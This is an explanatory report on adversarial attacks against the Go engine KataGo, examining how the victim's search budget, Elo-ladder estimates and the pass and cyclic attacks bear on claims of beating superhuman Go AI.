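# Victim search budget as a fairness condition in wins against superhuman Go engines

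## How KataGo chooses a move, and what a search budget is

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go. David Wu published it in 2019, and by 2022 it was the strongest Go engine that anyone could download. Like DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo, KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is winning, and the search tries out sequences of moves before the engine chooses one. Whoever runs the engine sets its search budget, which is how much it may search on each move. The budget can range from no search to millions of positions.

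*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes programs trained to beat one particular KataGo network by provoking its mistakes. One program beat the network when the network played without search. Another won most games when the network searched ten million positions per move, which would take a high-end home computer over an hour each time. The network plays roughly like a weak professional without search and is far beyond any human at ten million positions per move, so a win against it is hard to interpret without knowing the search budget.

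### The Go that matters here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. One move can capture even a group of eighty stones. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

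Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning that their owner could not have saved them, remove those stones and count. Programs need a rule that works without discussion, and most of the games in this report use a version of the one Tromp and Taylor set out in *The game of Go*. A player scores one point for each of their stones on the board, plus one for each empty point that connects only to their own colour. Removing dead stones by agreement is an optional amendment to this rule.

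Human scoring and Tromp-Taylor scoring can give very different results. Suppose White has surrounded sixty points and Black has placed one hopeless stone inside. Humans would remove the stone and give White all sixty points. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the 59 empty points connect to both colours and count for nobody, so White has to capture the stone before the game ends to score the area.

Wang and colleagues used a slightly softer version, which does remove enemy stones from areas surrounded by a group that is safe even if its owner always passes. Under KataGo's rules document, this exception applies only where at most one point in the area doesn't touch such a group, so it excludes large open territories. KataGo had trained on variants of these rules, and the experimenters configured it to play by them.

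### From network to move

KataGo's network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy output gives every legal move a probability, called its prior, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes the rest of the engine as "reading on top of the network", which means playing out the suggested moves, running the network on the resulting positions, and checking whether its initial assessment was wrong.

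The method for this is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It grows a tree of positions from the current one, the root, and each round of growth is a playout:

1. Starting at the root, the program gives every legal move a score and follows the move with the highest.
2. At the next position the opponent is to move, so the program does the same calculation from the opponent's side.
3. The walk goes on until it steps to a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds that position and runs the network on it.
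4. The new value goes into the running average of every position along the path.

The score in the first step is what decides where the search looks. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives it for a move c as

score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions searched beneath the move, P(c) is the move's prior from the policy network, N(c) is the number of playouts through it, and N is the total for all moves at that position. The V term favours moves that have scored well in the search, and the other term favours moves with a high prior and few playouts. A move with no playouts has no average yet, so KataGo gives it the value of the current position minus 0.2 × √E, where E is the combined prior of the moves already tried. When the budget runs out, the engine picks a move at random, with higher odds for moves that received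 more playouts, so it usually plays the most-searched move.

### A saving move with a prior of 1 percent

Suppose a large group is in danger and only one move saves it. The policy network gives that move a prior of 1 percent and gives the other 99 percent to a natural-looking move that loses the group. At first, the value network's evaluations of the losing move don't reflect the loss.

With no search, the engine chooses its move from the policy network alone, and the group dies. The value network's accuracy on the position after the saving move doesn't matter, because the engine never runs the network on that position.

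With search, the outcome depends on the budget. The table shows the two scores as the natural move receives more playouts. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Both columns omit the value of the current position, which is the same in both scores.

| Playouts on the natural move | Score of the natural move | Score of the saving move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | −0.188 |
| 100 | 0.108 | −0.089 |
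| 400 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| 506 | 0.0483 | 0.0484 |

The search gives the saving move its first playout only after giving 506 to the natural but losing move. Discovering the danger before then hardly helps. Every playout so far has gone through the losing move, so when that move's average value drops sharply, the value of the current position drops with it, and so does the default value of the untried saving move.

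If the value network then correctly rates the saving move as good, almost every further playout goes there. The move still needs about 500 playouts to overtake the natural move's count. In this position, KataGo misses the saving move with a budget of 100 or 600 playouts and plays it with a little over 1,000.

The correct move's prior can be well below one percent. KataGo's methods page shows three blind spots of an older network in which the correct move had priors of 0.11, 0.03 and 0.008 percent. By the same arithmetic, the search would need roughly 29,000, 374,000 and 5.2 million playouts before it tried those moves once. These figures are illustrative, because a real position has more than two candidate moves, and because since 2021 KataGo has adjusted the constant 1.1 to how widely the results vary and given more weight to evaluations in which the network is confident. Each tenfold drop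 in the prior can require up to a hundred times as many playouts.

Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on real games. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions, each the last point at which KataGo, searching 1,600 positions per move, could have avoided a loss. When the team raised the budget to 5,000, the engine preferred a winning move in two of the ten, and at 500,000 it did so in eight. More search can find the saving move but does not guarantee it. The value network also has to evaluate the saving line correctly, and it was often badly wrong in these positions.

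### Why the priors are what they are

KataGo trains by playing against itself. Its policy network learns to match the share of playouts that the search gave each move, and its value network learns to predict who won. The search is stronger than the policy network alone, so imitating it improves the network, which makes later searches stronger. In Wu's original run, these training searches grew from 600 to 1,000 playouts. The later public run, to which volunteers contribute computing time, used 1,500.

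This explains why KataGo can play well without search, since the policy network has learned from the results of millions of searches. It also explains how a blind spot can last. According to the KataGo methods page, if the search undervalues a tactic, the training data fill up with games that confirm the error, and the prior falls towards zero. A training search of 1,500 playouts would never reach a move with a prior of 0.03 percent unless something else pushed it there. KataGo adds random noise to the priors during training so that the search will try such moves, but this only helps if the position comes up and the noise raises the prior of the right move.

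### What counts as a visit

Search budgets in this field are usually measured in visits per move. A visit is one step of the search, in which the network usually evaluates one more position. KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, distinguishes visits from playouts. Suppose the engine searched 200 positions last turn and 50 of them are still relevant after the opponent's reply. A limit of 200 visits then allows 150 new positions, while a limit of 200 playouts allows 200 new ones. For most purposes the difference is small enough to ignore.

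With a budget of 1 visit, the engine does no search and only evaluates the current position and plays from its priors. Wu, writing as lightvector on a Go forum, defines the "raw policy" the same way in *Interesting top policy move*, as the choice the engine would make "with only 1 playout". *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) also uses "1 victim visit" to mean that the victim does no search.

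A visit count is a useful but imperfect measure of effort. Running many search threads at once makes the engine somewhat weaker at the same count, and Wang and colleagues needed 1,024 threads to get through games at ten million visits. A bigger problem is that the sample configuration, which allows 500 visits, cuts the search to as little as 40 percent of that when the engine is winning easily, so that human opponents do not have to wait. The file includes advice to turn this off for controlled matches. The setting matters for attacks because, in the games Wang and colleagues studied, the victim's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99 percent until shortly before its position collapsed. An online bot with a nominal 500 visits could therefore be using only 200 during the part of the game that decides the result.

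### How the attacks work

The engine under attack is the victim, and the player trying to exploit it is the adversary. In Wang and colleagues' setup, the victim is frozen, so it does not learn during or between games. The adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. The only special access it has is gray-box access, which means it can run the victim's network on any position and see the outputs, but cannot inspect the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has at least this much access, and KataGo is free to download.

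The adversary starts from a randomly initialised network and learns from games against the victim. It trains only on its own turns, because learning to copy the victim's moves would work against exploiting it. A beginner loses every game to a strong engine and learns slowly, so the team used a curriculum. For the cyclic attack, which captures a ring-shaped group, training began against an early, weak KataGo network without search and moved to a later one whenever the adversary was winning more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the newest network without search, the victim's budget rose to 2 visits, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072, with the win rate required at each step raised to 75 percent. The adversary for the pass attack, which tempts the victim to pass too early, trained only against victims without search.

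The adversary also searches, using a standard 600 visits per move, which Tseng and colleagues kept in their later experiments. A victim with ten million visits uses roughly 16,000 times as many, so deeper search by the adversary does not explain a win against it.

Ordinary MCTS would serve the adversary badly here, since it assumes that the opponent chooses moves with the same network as the player. Wang and colleagues replaced it with Adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS), which consults the victim's network wherever the victim is to move. It comes in two main versions:

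- The sampling version, A-MCTS-S, draws the victim's reply straight from the victim's policy network. This is cheap, and it amounts to treating the victim as an engine with no search.
- The recursive version, A-MCTS-R, runs a fresh search on the victim's behalf at each of those points. With matching settings it models the victim as well as anything can, apart from the randomness in the search itself, but it multiplies the adversary's costs by the victim's budget. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, 600 adversary visits turn into about 2.5 million.

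At high budgets the full recursive version is impractical, so most of the published results against strong victims come from an adversary that predicts its opponent's moves inaccurately. This makes any curve of win rate against victim visits harder to interpret. As Wang and colleagues note, an attack may weaken with more victim visits because the victim plays better or because the adversary predicts it less accurately. They examined five positions where an adversary using a close variant of the sampling version had made a mistake that lost a won game against a victim with a million visits. When they instead simulated the victim with a smaller search, ten visits were enough to correct the mistake in two positions, and 100,000 corrected it in all five. These few positions were hand-picked, but they suggest that some of the victim's added resistance at larger budgets comes from the adversary's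 poor predictions.

Someone could beat KataGo by training a better engine, but Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack. They look for non-transitive results, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle is good evidence that the adversary has found a specific weakness and is not simply the stronger player. However, it sets no minimum strength for the victim, since KataGo can complete the cycle with 1 visit as well as with ten million.

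## How strong KataGo is at each search budget

Wang and colleagues estimated the playing strength of the KataGo network that the first attacks targeted through a chain of other engines, the first of which had played professionals. Tseng and colleagues later built on the same chain. None of the published estimates for this network come from its own games against professionals.

This network was the strongest one with enough rated games for a reliable rating when Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments in 2022. Some larger KataGo networks may have been up to 150 rating points stronger, but they had played too few games for anyone to be sure.

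### Elo ratings

Elo is a rating scale on which only differences matter. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player is expected to win 50 percent of games against an equally rated opponent, 64 percent with a lead of 100 points, 76 percent with 200 and 91 percent with 400, or ten wins for every loss. Conversely, a player who wins W games and loses L has a lead of about 400 × log₁₀(W/L) points, so a 90 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of 382 points.

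Rating differences add up. Suppose A beats B ten to one and B beats C ten to one. A is then 800 points above C, and the formula predicts that A will beat C a hundred to one, even if they have never played. This prediction holds only if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats stronger players will beat weaker ones by more. Rating an engine against humans it has never played depends on this assumption.

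The human ratings here come from goratings.org, which rates professional players. The world's top player was rated 3845 when Wang and colleagues made their estimate.

### From twenty games against professionals to a rating of 2738

The estimate has six steps:

1. ELF OpenGo, an open-source engine from Facebook, won all 20 of its games against four professionals, ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world at the time. Five of the games were against Shin Jin-seo, who was world number one by 2022. The engine used an early "prototype" network and 80,000 visits per move. Wang and colleagues assume that it would win at least 90 percent of games against the best human, and so place it 400 points higher, at 4245 or more.
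2. ELF OpenGo's final network was about 150 points stronger than the prototype, which makes 4395.
3. The best network in Wu's 2019 KataGo paper was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo's final one when both had 1,600 visits. If that also holds at 80,000 visits, the 2019 network is worth 4395 there too.
4. The 2022 network, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against a close equivalent of the 2019 network with 1,600 visits. This puts it about 823 points behind.
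5. Raising the 2019 network's budget from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 points, by extrapolation from games at smaller budgets.
6. The 2022 network without search is therefore 823 + 834 = 1,657 points below 4395, at about 2738.

A player rated 2738 would expect to win about one game in 590 against the top human. The appendix that contains this calculation describes the no-search network as a weak professional. The paper's main text refers to the appendix but calls the network "competitive with top professionals", which the calculation does not support. Readers who accept the main text's description will think that beating KataGo without search means beating one of the best players in the world.

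The first step in the chain is the least certain. Wang and colleagues point out that twenty wins in twenty games are statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83 percent. That rate would give a lead of 277 points instead of 400, measured against the four professionals as a group, three of them ranked 5th or lower. The record is just as compatible with a win rate of 99 percent, which is why the first steps are given as "4245 or more" and "4395 or more". The final figure omits "or more", although none of the steps in between justifies omitting it.

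The later steps add smaller errors. The fourth step relies on only 27 wins, so chance alone could move its gap by about 70 points either way, and the fifth extrapolates over a fiftyfold increase in search. Such estimates can be badly wrong. When Wang and colleagues rated an AlphaZero engine through different reference players, the results differed by more than 600 points.

### The second estimate, from an online server

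Three KataGo bots playing without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th on KGS, a server where people and programs play ranked Go online. Their network was about 10 points weaker than the one Wang and colleagues attacked. The researchers compared the bots with eight human accounts, ranked between 22nd and 54th on KGS, whose owners held European tournament rankings between 6th and 78th. This suggests that the bots played like a top-100 European player.

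This fits the first estimate reasonably well. Europe's highest-ranked professional had a rating of 2979 on goratings.org, and a player rated 2738 would expect to win about one game in five against him.

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for caution about KGS rankings. People concentrate less online than in a tournament, which would make the bots look too strong. Some players may cheat by consulting an engine, which would raise human ratings and make the bots look too weak. People can also play the same bot repeatedly and learn how to beat it while the bot stays the same, which lowers the bot's rating. The researchers note that such players are in a sense already running adversarial attacks.

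DeepMind's engines provide a rougher check. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing without search, was rated 3,055 on DeepMind's own scale. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the 2-dan professional Fan Hui, was rated 3,144. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the result again suggests that a well-trained network can play at professional level without looking ahead.

### The strength ladder

Games between KataGo networks at different budgets give the other ratings, starting from 2738. Wang and colleagues found that 8 visits added about 325 points over no search, and 512 visits added about 1,762. Tseng and colleagues' figures imply a rating of 5124 at 4,096 visits.

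KataGo's rating rises by 1,437 points between 8 and 512 visits, or about 240 points for each of the six doublings in search budget. The ratings marked with an asterisk, which fall between those two budgets, are interpolated at that rate and are not published figures.

| Visits per move | Estimated rating | Expected score against the top human of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2738 | 0.2% |
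| 8 | 3063 | 1% |
| 16* | 3300 | 4% |
| 32* | 3540 | 15% |
| 64* | 3780 | 41% |
| 128* | 4020 | 73% |
| 256* | 4260 | 92% |
| 512 | 4500 | 98% |
| 4,096 | 5124 | more than 99.9% |

At 8 visits the engine would rank somewhere in the world's top 500. The interpolated values could be off by a fair amount, because the gain per doubling of visits varies. It averages about 108 points from 1 to 8 visits, 240 from 8 to 512 and 208 from 512 to 4,096. For the 2019 network it was only about 148 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits.

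If "superhuman" means better than even odds against the best human, the 2022 network becomes superhuman at about 77 visits. Wang and colleagues more conservatively call it superhuman beyond 128 visits. Even at 128, the top human would expect to win about one game in four. They set a higher standard in their first step, where they treat ELF OpenGo as "strongly superhuman" because it would win at least 90 percent of the time. The 2022 network needs about 230 visits to meet that standard.

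Uncertainty in the chain carries over to these thresholds. If ELF OpenGo's lead over the top human was 277 points rather than 400, every rating in the table falls by 123. The even-odds threshold then rises from about 77 to 110 visits, and the 90 percent threshold from about 230 to 330.

The exact number of visits at which KataGo becomes superhuman makes no difference for many of the claimed victories. With 1 or 8 visits, the victim is weaker than the best humans on any plausible reading of the numbers. With 4,096 visits, its estimated rating would have to be almost 1,300 points too high for the top human to be equally strong. The exact threshold matters for games in which the victim used between 30 and a few hundred visits.

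The largest budget in the literature, ten million visits, has no published rating. Extrapolating from the rating at 4,096 visits at the slowest rate above, 148 points per doubling, gives about 6,800. Wang and colleagues used 1,024 search threads at this budget, which would lower the rating. Tseng and colleagues cite KataGo's internal benchmarks, which suggest that each extra thread loses about 2 points at budgets above 5,000 visits. If that held for a thousand threads, which is doubtful, the loss would be about 2,000 points, and the engine would still be about 900 points above the best human.

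### Why a later paper uses 64 visits

Tseng and colleagues give 64 visits as the superhuman threshold, half the figure in the earlier paper, mainly because they attacked a better network. Their project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, identifies it as an 18-block network from December 2023. It has 26 million parameters, compared with the 2022 network's 47 million, but plays better at the same number of visits.

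They rated it by playing it against older KataGo networks at various search budgets. With 64 visits, it rated 1,213 points above the 2022 network without search, which has a rating of 2738, so its own rating is 3951. A network from May 2024 reached 3967 at the same budget. The 2022 network with 64 visits has an interpolated rating of about 3780.

The benchmark for human strength is the highest rating anyone had ever held on goratings.org, which was 3877 as of May 2024. The December 2023 network with 64 visits is rated 74 points higher, which implies an expected score of about 60 percent against a player at that peak. It would need roughly 160 to 180 visits to score 90 percent, if its rating rises with search about as fast as the 2022 network's does.

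Both papers start from 2738, so the second estimate doesn't independently confirm the first. Lowering the ELF OpenGo anchor by 123 points would put the December 2023 network at 3828 with 64 visits, just below the human record.

The threshold for superhuman play therefore depends on the network and the standard used. Applying the 64-visit threshold to the 2022 network would mean calling it superhuman at a budget where it probably loses to the top human slightly more often than it wins. Tseng and colleagues' engine, which uses a different type of neural network called a transformer, needs tens of thousands of visits to reach the same level.

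### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's networks have kept improving. According to KataGo's record of its earlier training runs, the networks of June 2020 were more than 700 points above those of the June 2019 run. The public run that followed is still under way. Its website, KataGo Distributed Training, announced the first of a series of 28-block networks in May 2024 and described the series as by far the strongest yet at equal visits. The site added another strong 28-block network in March 2026 and a much wider 40-block one in April. All of these are convolutional networks, the type that the early attacks targeted. By autumn 2026 the site's top-rated network was a transformer.

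The site's ratings come from more than two million games between KataGo networks, with budgets in the mid to high hundreds of playouts. They can't be read as human ratings, because the site's scale has a different zero point. For example, a forum exchange between lightvector and ez4u in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* gives an earlier 40-block network a rating of about 13,227. That is 9,000 points above the world number one's rating, but the gap doesn't measure a difference in strength. The site's ratings do rank the networks and show the differences between them, though according to the site these differences "might still be mildly inflated" because the networks only play each other.

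It also compares networks at equal visits, which favours large ones, since each of their visits takes more computing. The site estimates that doubling speed adds 150 to 250 points, about as much as doubling visits does on the ladder above. If the newer convolutional networks are stronger per visit than those of 2023 and early 2024, as the site's descriptions suggest, they probably become superhuman below 64 visits, but no published estimate places them on the human scale.

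In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, still world number one, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reported that he lost the first and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. Shin had a two-stone handicap, an important condition that the headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves out.

Shin Jin-seo played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which means he started with two extra stones on the board. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) put their value at about 17 points. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) put Shin's lead at the start of the deciding game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99 percent. Shin had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not search during his turns. According to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투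 끝에 4집반승*, his 4.5-point win in the second game was the first by any professional against KataGo in an official game.

The result is consistent with KataGo being clearly superhuman in an even game. If the best human needs two stones to win two games out of three, the engine was probably a stone or two stronger than he was, though three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. The match doesn't add a point to the ladder, because KataGo's search budget was 20 seconds rather than a set number of visits. A high-end home computer that takes over an hour to search ten million positions with the 2022 network would search at most about 55,000 in 20 seconds, and the number would be far lower with a larger network or a weaker machine.

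Shin doesn't seem to have used the kind of exploit described in the attack papers. According to 羊城晚报, in the second game he chose a long, well-known corner sequence to settle much of the board early, then protected his lead. The match is therefore evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength under one set of conditions.

### What the ladder assumes

Every step of the estimate after the first relies on transitivity, which fails for these attacks. The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained for the cyclic attack won 97 percent of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. Under the Elo formula, that win rate implies a rating of roughly 5,700, about 600 points above the network's 5,124. A player with that rating should beat the best human practically every time and an amateur even more reliably, but a human amateur beat the adversary.

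No single rating for this adversary could predict both results. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. On that view, an opponent that can beat KataGo should be good at Go in general.

The ladder still has some value because it consists of games among ELF OpenGo, professionals and KataGo networks, all trained to play Go well, and includes no adversaries. Transitivity can hold fairly well among such players and still fail completely for a program trained to exploit one of them.

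Wang and colleagues also ran ELF OpenGo at 80,000 visits and a third engine, Leela Zero, at up to 40,000 visits against the 2022 network with 128 visits. Both engines won most of their games. ELF OpenGo's result is consistent with the ladder, which places it almost 400 points higher than the 2022 network at 128 visits. The researchers cite the wins as confirmation that both engines are superhuman, reasoning that the 2022 network is superhuman at 128 visits. For ELF OpenGo that argument is circular, because the 128-visit estimate assumes that ELF OpenGo is superhuman. The games show that the ratings are roughly consistent across engines, but they add no evidence of how the engines compare with humans.

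Games between similar engines may also exaggerate differences in strength. A network that reads slightly deeper than an otherwise similar one may beat it almost every time, while a human who thinks differently would notice less of a difference between the two. This exaggeration would make the estimate of KataGo's superhuman threshold too high, because the chain of comparisons starts from a very strong engine and works down. If all the differences between engines are a fifth too large, the 2022 network without search is closer in strength to ELF OpenGo, so its rating is above 2738 and it needs only 50 to 60 visits to match the top human, instead of 77.

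A shared weakness is harder to correct for. Engines trained by self-play may all misjudge the same kind of position. When they play each other, neither side exploits the mistake, so it hardly affects their ratings, and more rating games of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

"Superhuman" can still have a definite meaning if it refers to results against ordinary strong opponents. An engine is superhuman at a given budget if it would win most games against the best human, provided the human plays as they would against another top professional. ELF OpenGo's 20 wins are direct evidence of this kind, and the ladder extends it to KataGo with more uncertainty at each step. An engine can meet this definition and still be easy to exploit. Someone who uses a trick to beat the 2022 network at 4,096 visits has beaten a superhuman player, even if they would lose to any professional.

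## The pass attack on KataGo without search

The first claimed victory over KataGo by a program trained to exploit it came in November 2022. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reported that its adversary won 999 of 1,000 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. The final version of the paper, which has a new title, reports 1,047 wins in 1,048 games.

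The adversary plays terribly by ordinary standards. It takes a small corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and places easily captured stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo passes before capturing them, and the adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the adversary gets its whole corner, while its stones in KataGo's area prevent most of KataGo's much larger territory from counting.

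KataGo could have spoiled the corner just as easily. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, discussed one of the published games, in which KataGo was White, in xutw21's Reddit thread about the paper. He pointed out that a single white stone in the black corner, even a hopeless one, would have cancelled Black's territory there. White would then have won by komi, the bonus White gets for moving second, which was 6.5 points in these experiments.

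Training the adversary took 20.4 V100 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimate that training KataGo's network took at least 15,881, so the adversary used about 0.13 percent as much compute. They based their estimate on the 6,730 GPU-days that KataGo's developers documented for an earlier run, scaled up by the amount of training data added since. The first version of the paper gave 0.3 percent, which was a ratio of training steps. With so little training, the adversary is very unlikely to have won by becoming a better Go player than KataGo, and human amateurs beat it easily.

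### Why KataGo passes

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games to find out why KataGo was losing. It lost the 247 games in which it passed and won the three in which it didn't.

In all 250 games, KataGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent after its last move. On average the network predicted a win by 134.5 points, but KataGo would lose by 86 if the adversary passed next. The prediction was therefore off by about 220 points on a board with 361 intersections. The adversary's own network had a typical error of about 2 points near the end of the same games, so networks of this kind can learn to score such positions. The researchers conjecture that KataGo's self-play had produced very few games like these.

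To test whether passing caused the victim's losses, the researchers changed its code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that was already completely safe. The same adversary then lost all 1,600 games. The change has a drawback for human opponents, because KataGo now plays on long after the game is decided. The average game against the adversary grew from 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game.

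The weakness is also partly specific to one network. The adversary began training against an older KataGo network, taken from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's own training. For much of the run, it beat both the old network and the newest one in more than 90 percent of games. By the end, it had specialised so far against the newest network that it won only about 22 percent of games against the old one, though the old one is weaker at ordinary Go.

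### How the attack fares as search grows

Wang and colleagues then let the victim search, and gave the adversary 200 visits per move. The table gives the results from the final version of the paper, with the victim's estimated rating at each search budget. Asterisks mark interpolated ratings. The "sampling" adversary models the victim as doing no search, while the "recursive" one simulates the victim's search at its real budget.

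| Victim visits | Victim's estimated rating | Adversary's search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2738 | sampling | 100% |
| 8 | 3063 | sampling | 15.3% |
| 8 | 3063 | recursive | 87.8% |
| 16 | 3300* | recursive | 8% |
| 32 or more | 3540* or more | either | the attack fails |

The largest budget at which the attack clearly works is 8 visits. At that budget, KataGo is rated almost 800 points below the top human of 2022.

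The two results at 8 visits come from the same victim, so the difference comes from how well each adversary predicts it. A victim with 8 visits still passes too early in many positions, but an adversary that models it as playing without search usually fails to reach them. Giving the sampling adversary more visits of its own didn't help. At 16 visits even accurate prediction barely helps, which suggests that the victim no longer passes too early.

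A little search is enough to stop the attack because KataGo needs to look only two moves ahead, at its own pass and the opponent's pass in reply. Two passes end the game, and the search scores a finished game by the rules instead of using the value network. The network's error of 220 points therefore drops out of the calculation as soon as the search tries the second pass. The number of visits this takes depends mainly on the policy network's prior for the opponent's pass. In most blind spots, the search stops long before the end of the game and has to use the value network's estimate of an unfinished position.

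FAR AI's *Pass attack*, on the project website, likewise puts the limit at around 8 visits. FAR AI is a research organisation where several of the authors worked. At that budget, the adversary loses when KataGo plays the game out to the end, on an almost full board.

The adversary behind this curve trained only against victims without search, so the curve shows how well a no-search exploit carries over to a searching engine. It doesn't show that KataGo with 32 visits is safe from an adversary trained against 32 visits. In 2022 the team wrote that it lacked the computing power to run that experiment. When the team later trained an adversary against searching victims, it used victims that could not pass early, so that the adversary would not get stuck on the same trick. This training produced the cyclic attack.

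### Random moves near the edge

Winning some games against KataGo without search doesn't even require a trained adversary. Wang and colleagues wrote four simple programs by hand and ran them against the same network:

- Edge plays random legal moves in the outermost ring of the board that still has room.
- Spiral fills the same rings in counterclockwise order.
- Random plays any legal move, with equal probability.
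- Mirror Go copies the opponent's last move, reflected across a diagonal of the board.

When KataGo passes, each program also passes if that would win the game.

Edge, which plays random moves near the edge of the board, did best, winning 45 percent of its games as White against KataGo without search. Under the Elo formula, that score would put Edge only 35 points below KataGo, at about 2700, the rating of a weak professional. The older network lost every game to both Edge and Random. None of the four programs worked well against either network once the network had at least 4 visits.

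These wins are much less impressive than the trained adversary's. Most of them came from komi, so the programs almost never won as Black, and on average they finished behind on points. The trained adversary wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points. The researchers also tried to copy its strategy by hand, but in 2022 they succeeded only after turning on friendlyPassOk, a KataGo option that makes the engine more likely to pass and that was off in all their experiments. The trained adversary's play seems more precise than its crude strategy suggests.

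Even so, the baselines show that a win over a no-search engine proves little about the opponent's strength. The estimate of 2738 may well be right for games against people who are trying to play good Go. But placing stones at random along the edge beats KataGo without search in almost half of games, and nobody could do that against a human professional. An attack on a no-search engine therefore has to do much better than Edge before its win rate means anything, and the pass attack does. To show more than a fault that a little search removes, it would also have to keep working past 4 visits, but it lasts only slightly longer than random play as search increases.

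### From "professional-level" to "superhuman"

The title of the 2022 paper called KataGo "professional-level", which fairly describes the victim without search. The abstracts also gave a win rate against KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman". Wang and colleagues reported this as over 80 percent in their abstract for a deep reinforcement learning workshop, but as over 50 percent in the abstracts for a machine learning safety workshop and the paper's first public version. None of these abstracts gives the number of visits KataGo had.

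In the body of the first public version, the "over 50 percent" is a 54 percent win rate for the pass attack against KataGo's newest network with 64 visits. The adversary used the sampling search with 4,096 visits, 64 times as many as the victim. The recursive adversary won 49 percent of games with 200 visits, using a broadly similar amount of computation. Against 128 visits it won less than 10 percent.

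The origin of "over 80 percent" is less clear. The closest figure in the first public version is the sampling adversary's 80 percent win rate against KataGo at 32 visits. If the workshop abstract was based on that result, "near-superhuman" overstated KataGo's strength, because its expected score against the best human is only about 15 percent at 32 visits, compared with 41 percent at 64.

However, the final version contradicts these results. In the November 2022 version, the recursive adversary won more than 99 percent of its games against a victim with 32 visits. In the final version, it wins only 8 percent against a victim with 16 visits and can't exploit one with 32 at all. Both versions describe an adversary with 34 million training steps and 200 visits, playing against the same KataGo network.

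A possible explanation appeared soon after the paper's first version, in a LessWrong discussion with the same title, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. A commenter relayed a message from David Wu, KataGo's creator, who had tried to reproduce the attack. Wu could get the network to pass when it played without search, but with even a tiny amount of search he couldn't make KataGo pass in the positions where it had passed in the published games.

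The commenter listed three possible causes: a difference between versions of KataGo, a fault in the researchers' modifications, or a bug in the code that KataGo uses to play matches against itself. Wu apparently considered the bug quite plausible. It would explain the high win rates at 32 and 64 visits and their disappearance from the final paper. The final figures are much closer to Wu's finding than to the original curve, but they don't fully support it, since the recursive adversary still won 87.8 percent of its games at 8 visits.

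By January 2023 the paper had its present title, with "Superhuman" in place of "Professional-Level". On a page dated 8 January, Wang and colleagues reported a win rate of over 99 percent against KataGo without search and, using the new cyclic attack, over 77 percent against KataGo with search. The reported results for the pass attack had become weaker, and its victims were never superhuman.

The final paper presents both attacks under one title, so a reader who sees "1,047 wins in 1,048 games" in a paper called *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* could easily assume that the victim in those games was superhuman. The project website adds a smaller exaggeration. It changes the paper's comparison with a top-100 European player to "a top-100 European professional", which describes a stronger opponent because most of Europe's top hundred players are not professionals.

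### Is the network on its own KataGo?

KataGo's passes in these games were mistakes, even though it would have won under human rules, because it receives the rules as an input and had trained under the ones used here. Much of the early argument online was about this difference in scoring.

The objection about search is harder to answer. Wang defended the result on LessWrong as "a genuine exploit of the KataGo policy network". He agreed that KataGo detects the danger when it searches more, but argued that this supports his case. The policy network is trained to imitate the search, so in his view it had been trained to avoid the pass and had failed to learn this.

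A LessWrong commenter replied that the network is meant to suggest moves for the search to check. "Its intuition isn't meant to solve all problems", the commenter wrote, adding that KataGo would have no need to search if it were. On this view, the attack exploited the network's mistakes after the search that checks its moves had been removed. The commenter also doubted that the network had been trained in any meaningful sense to avoid the pass, which it could have learned only if the right positions came up often enough in training.

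A Reddit user called ummicantthinkof1 explained how training with search could leave KataGo's policy network unable to answer some bad moves. Suppose that during training, KataGo's search considers placing a hopeless stone in enemy territory, finds the refutation, and rejects the move. The resulting position then never appears on the board, so the policy network never learns how to respond to it. Search compensates for this gap, so it affects play only when search is turned off.

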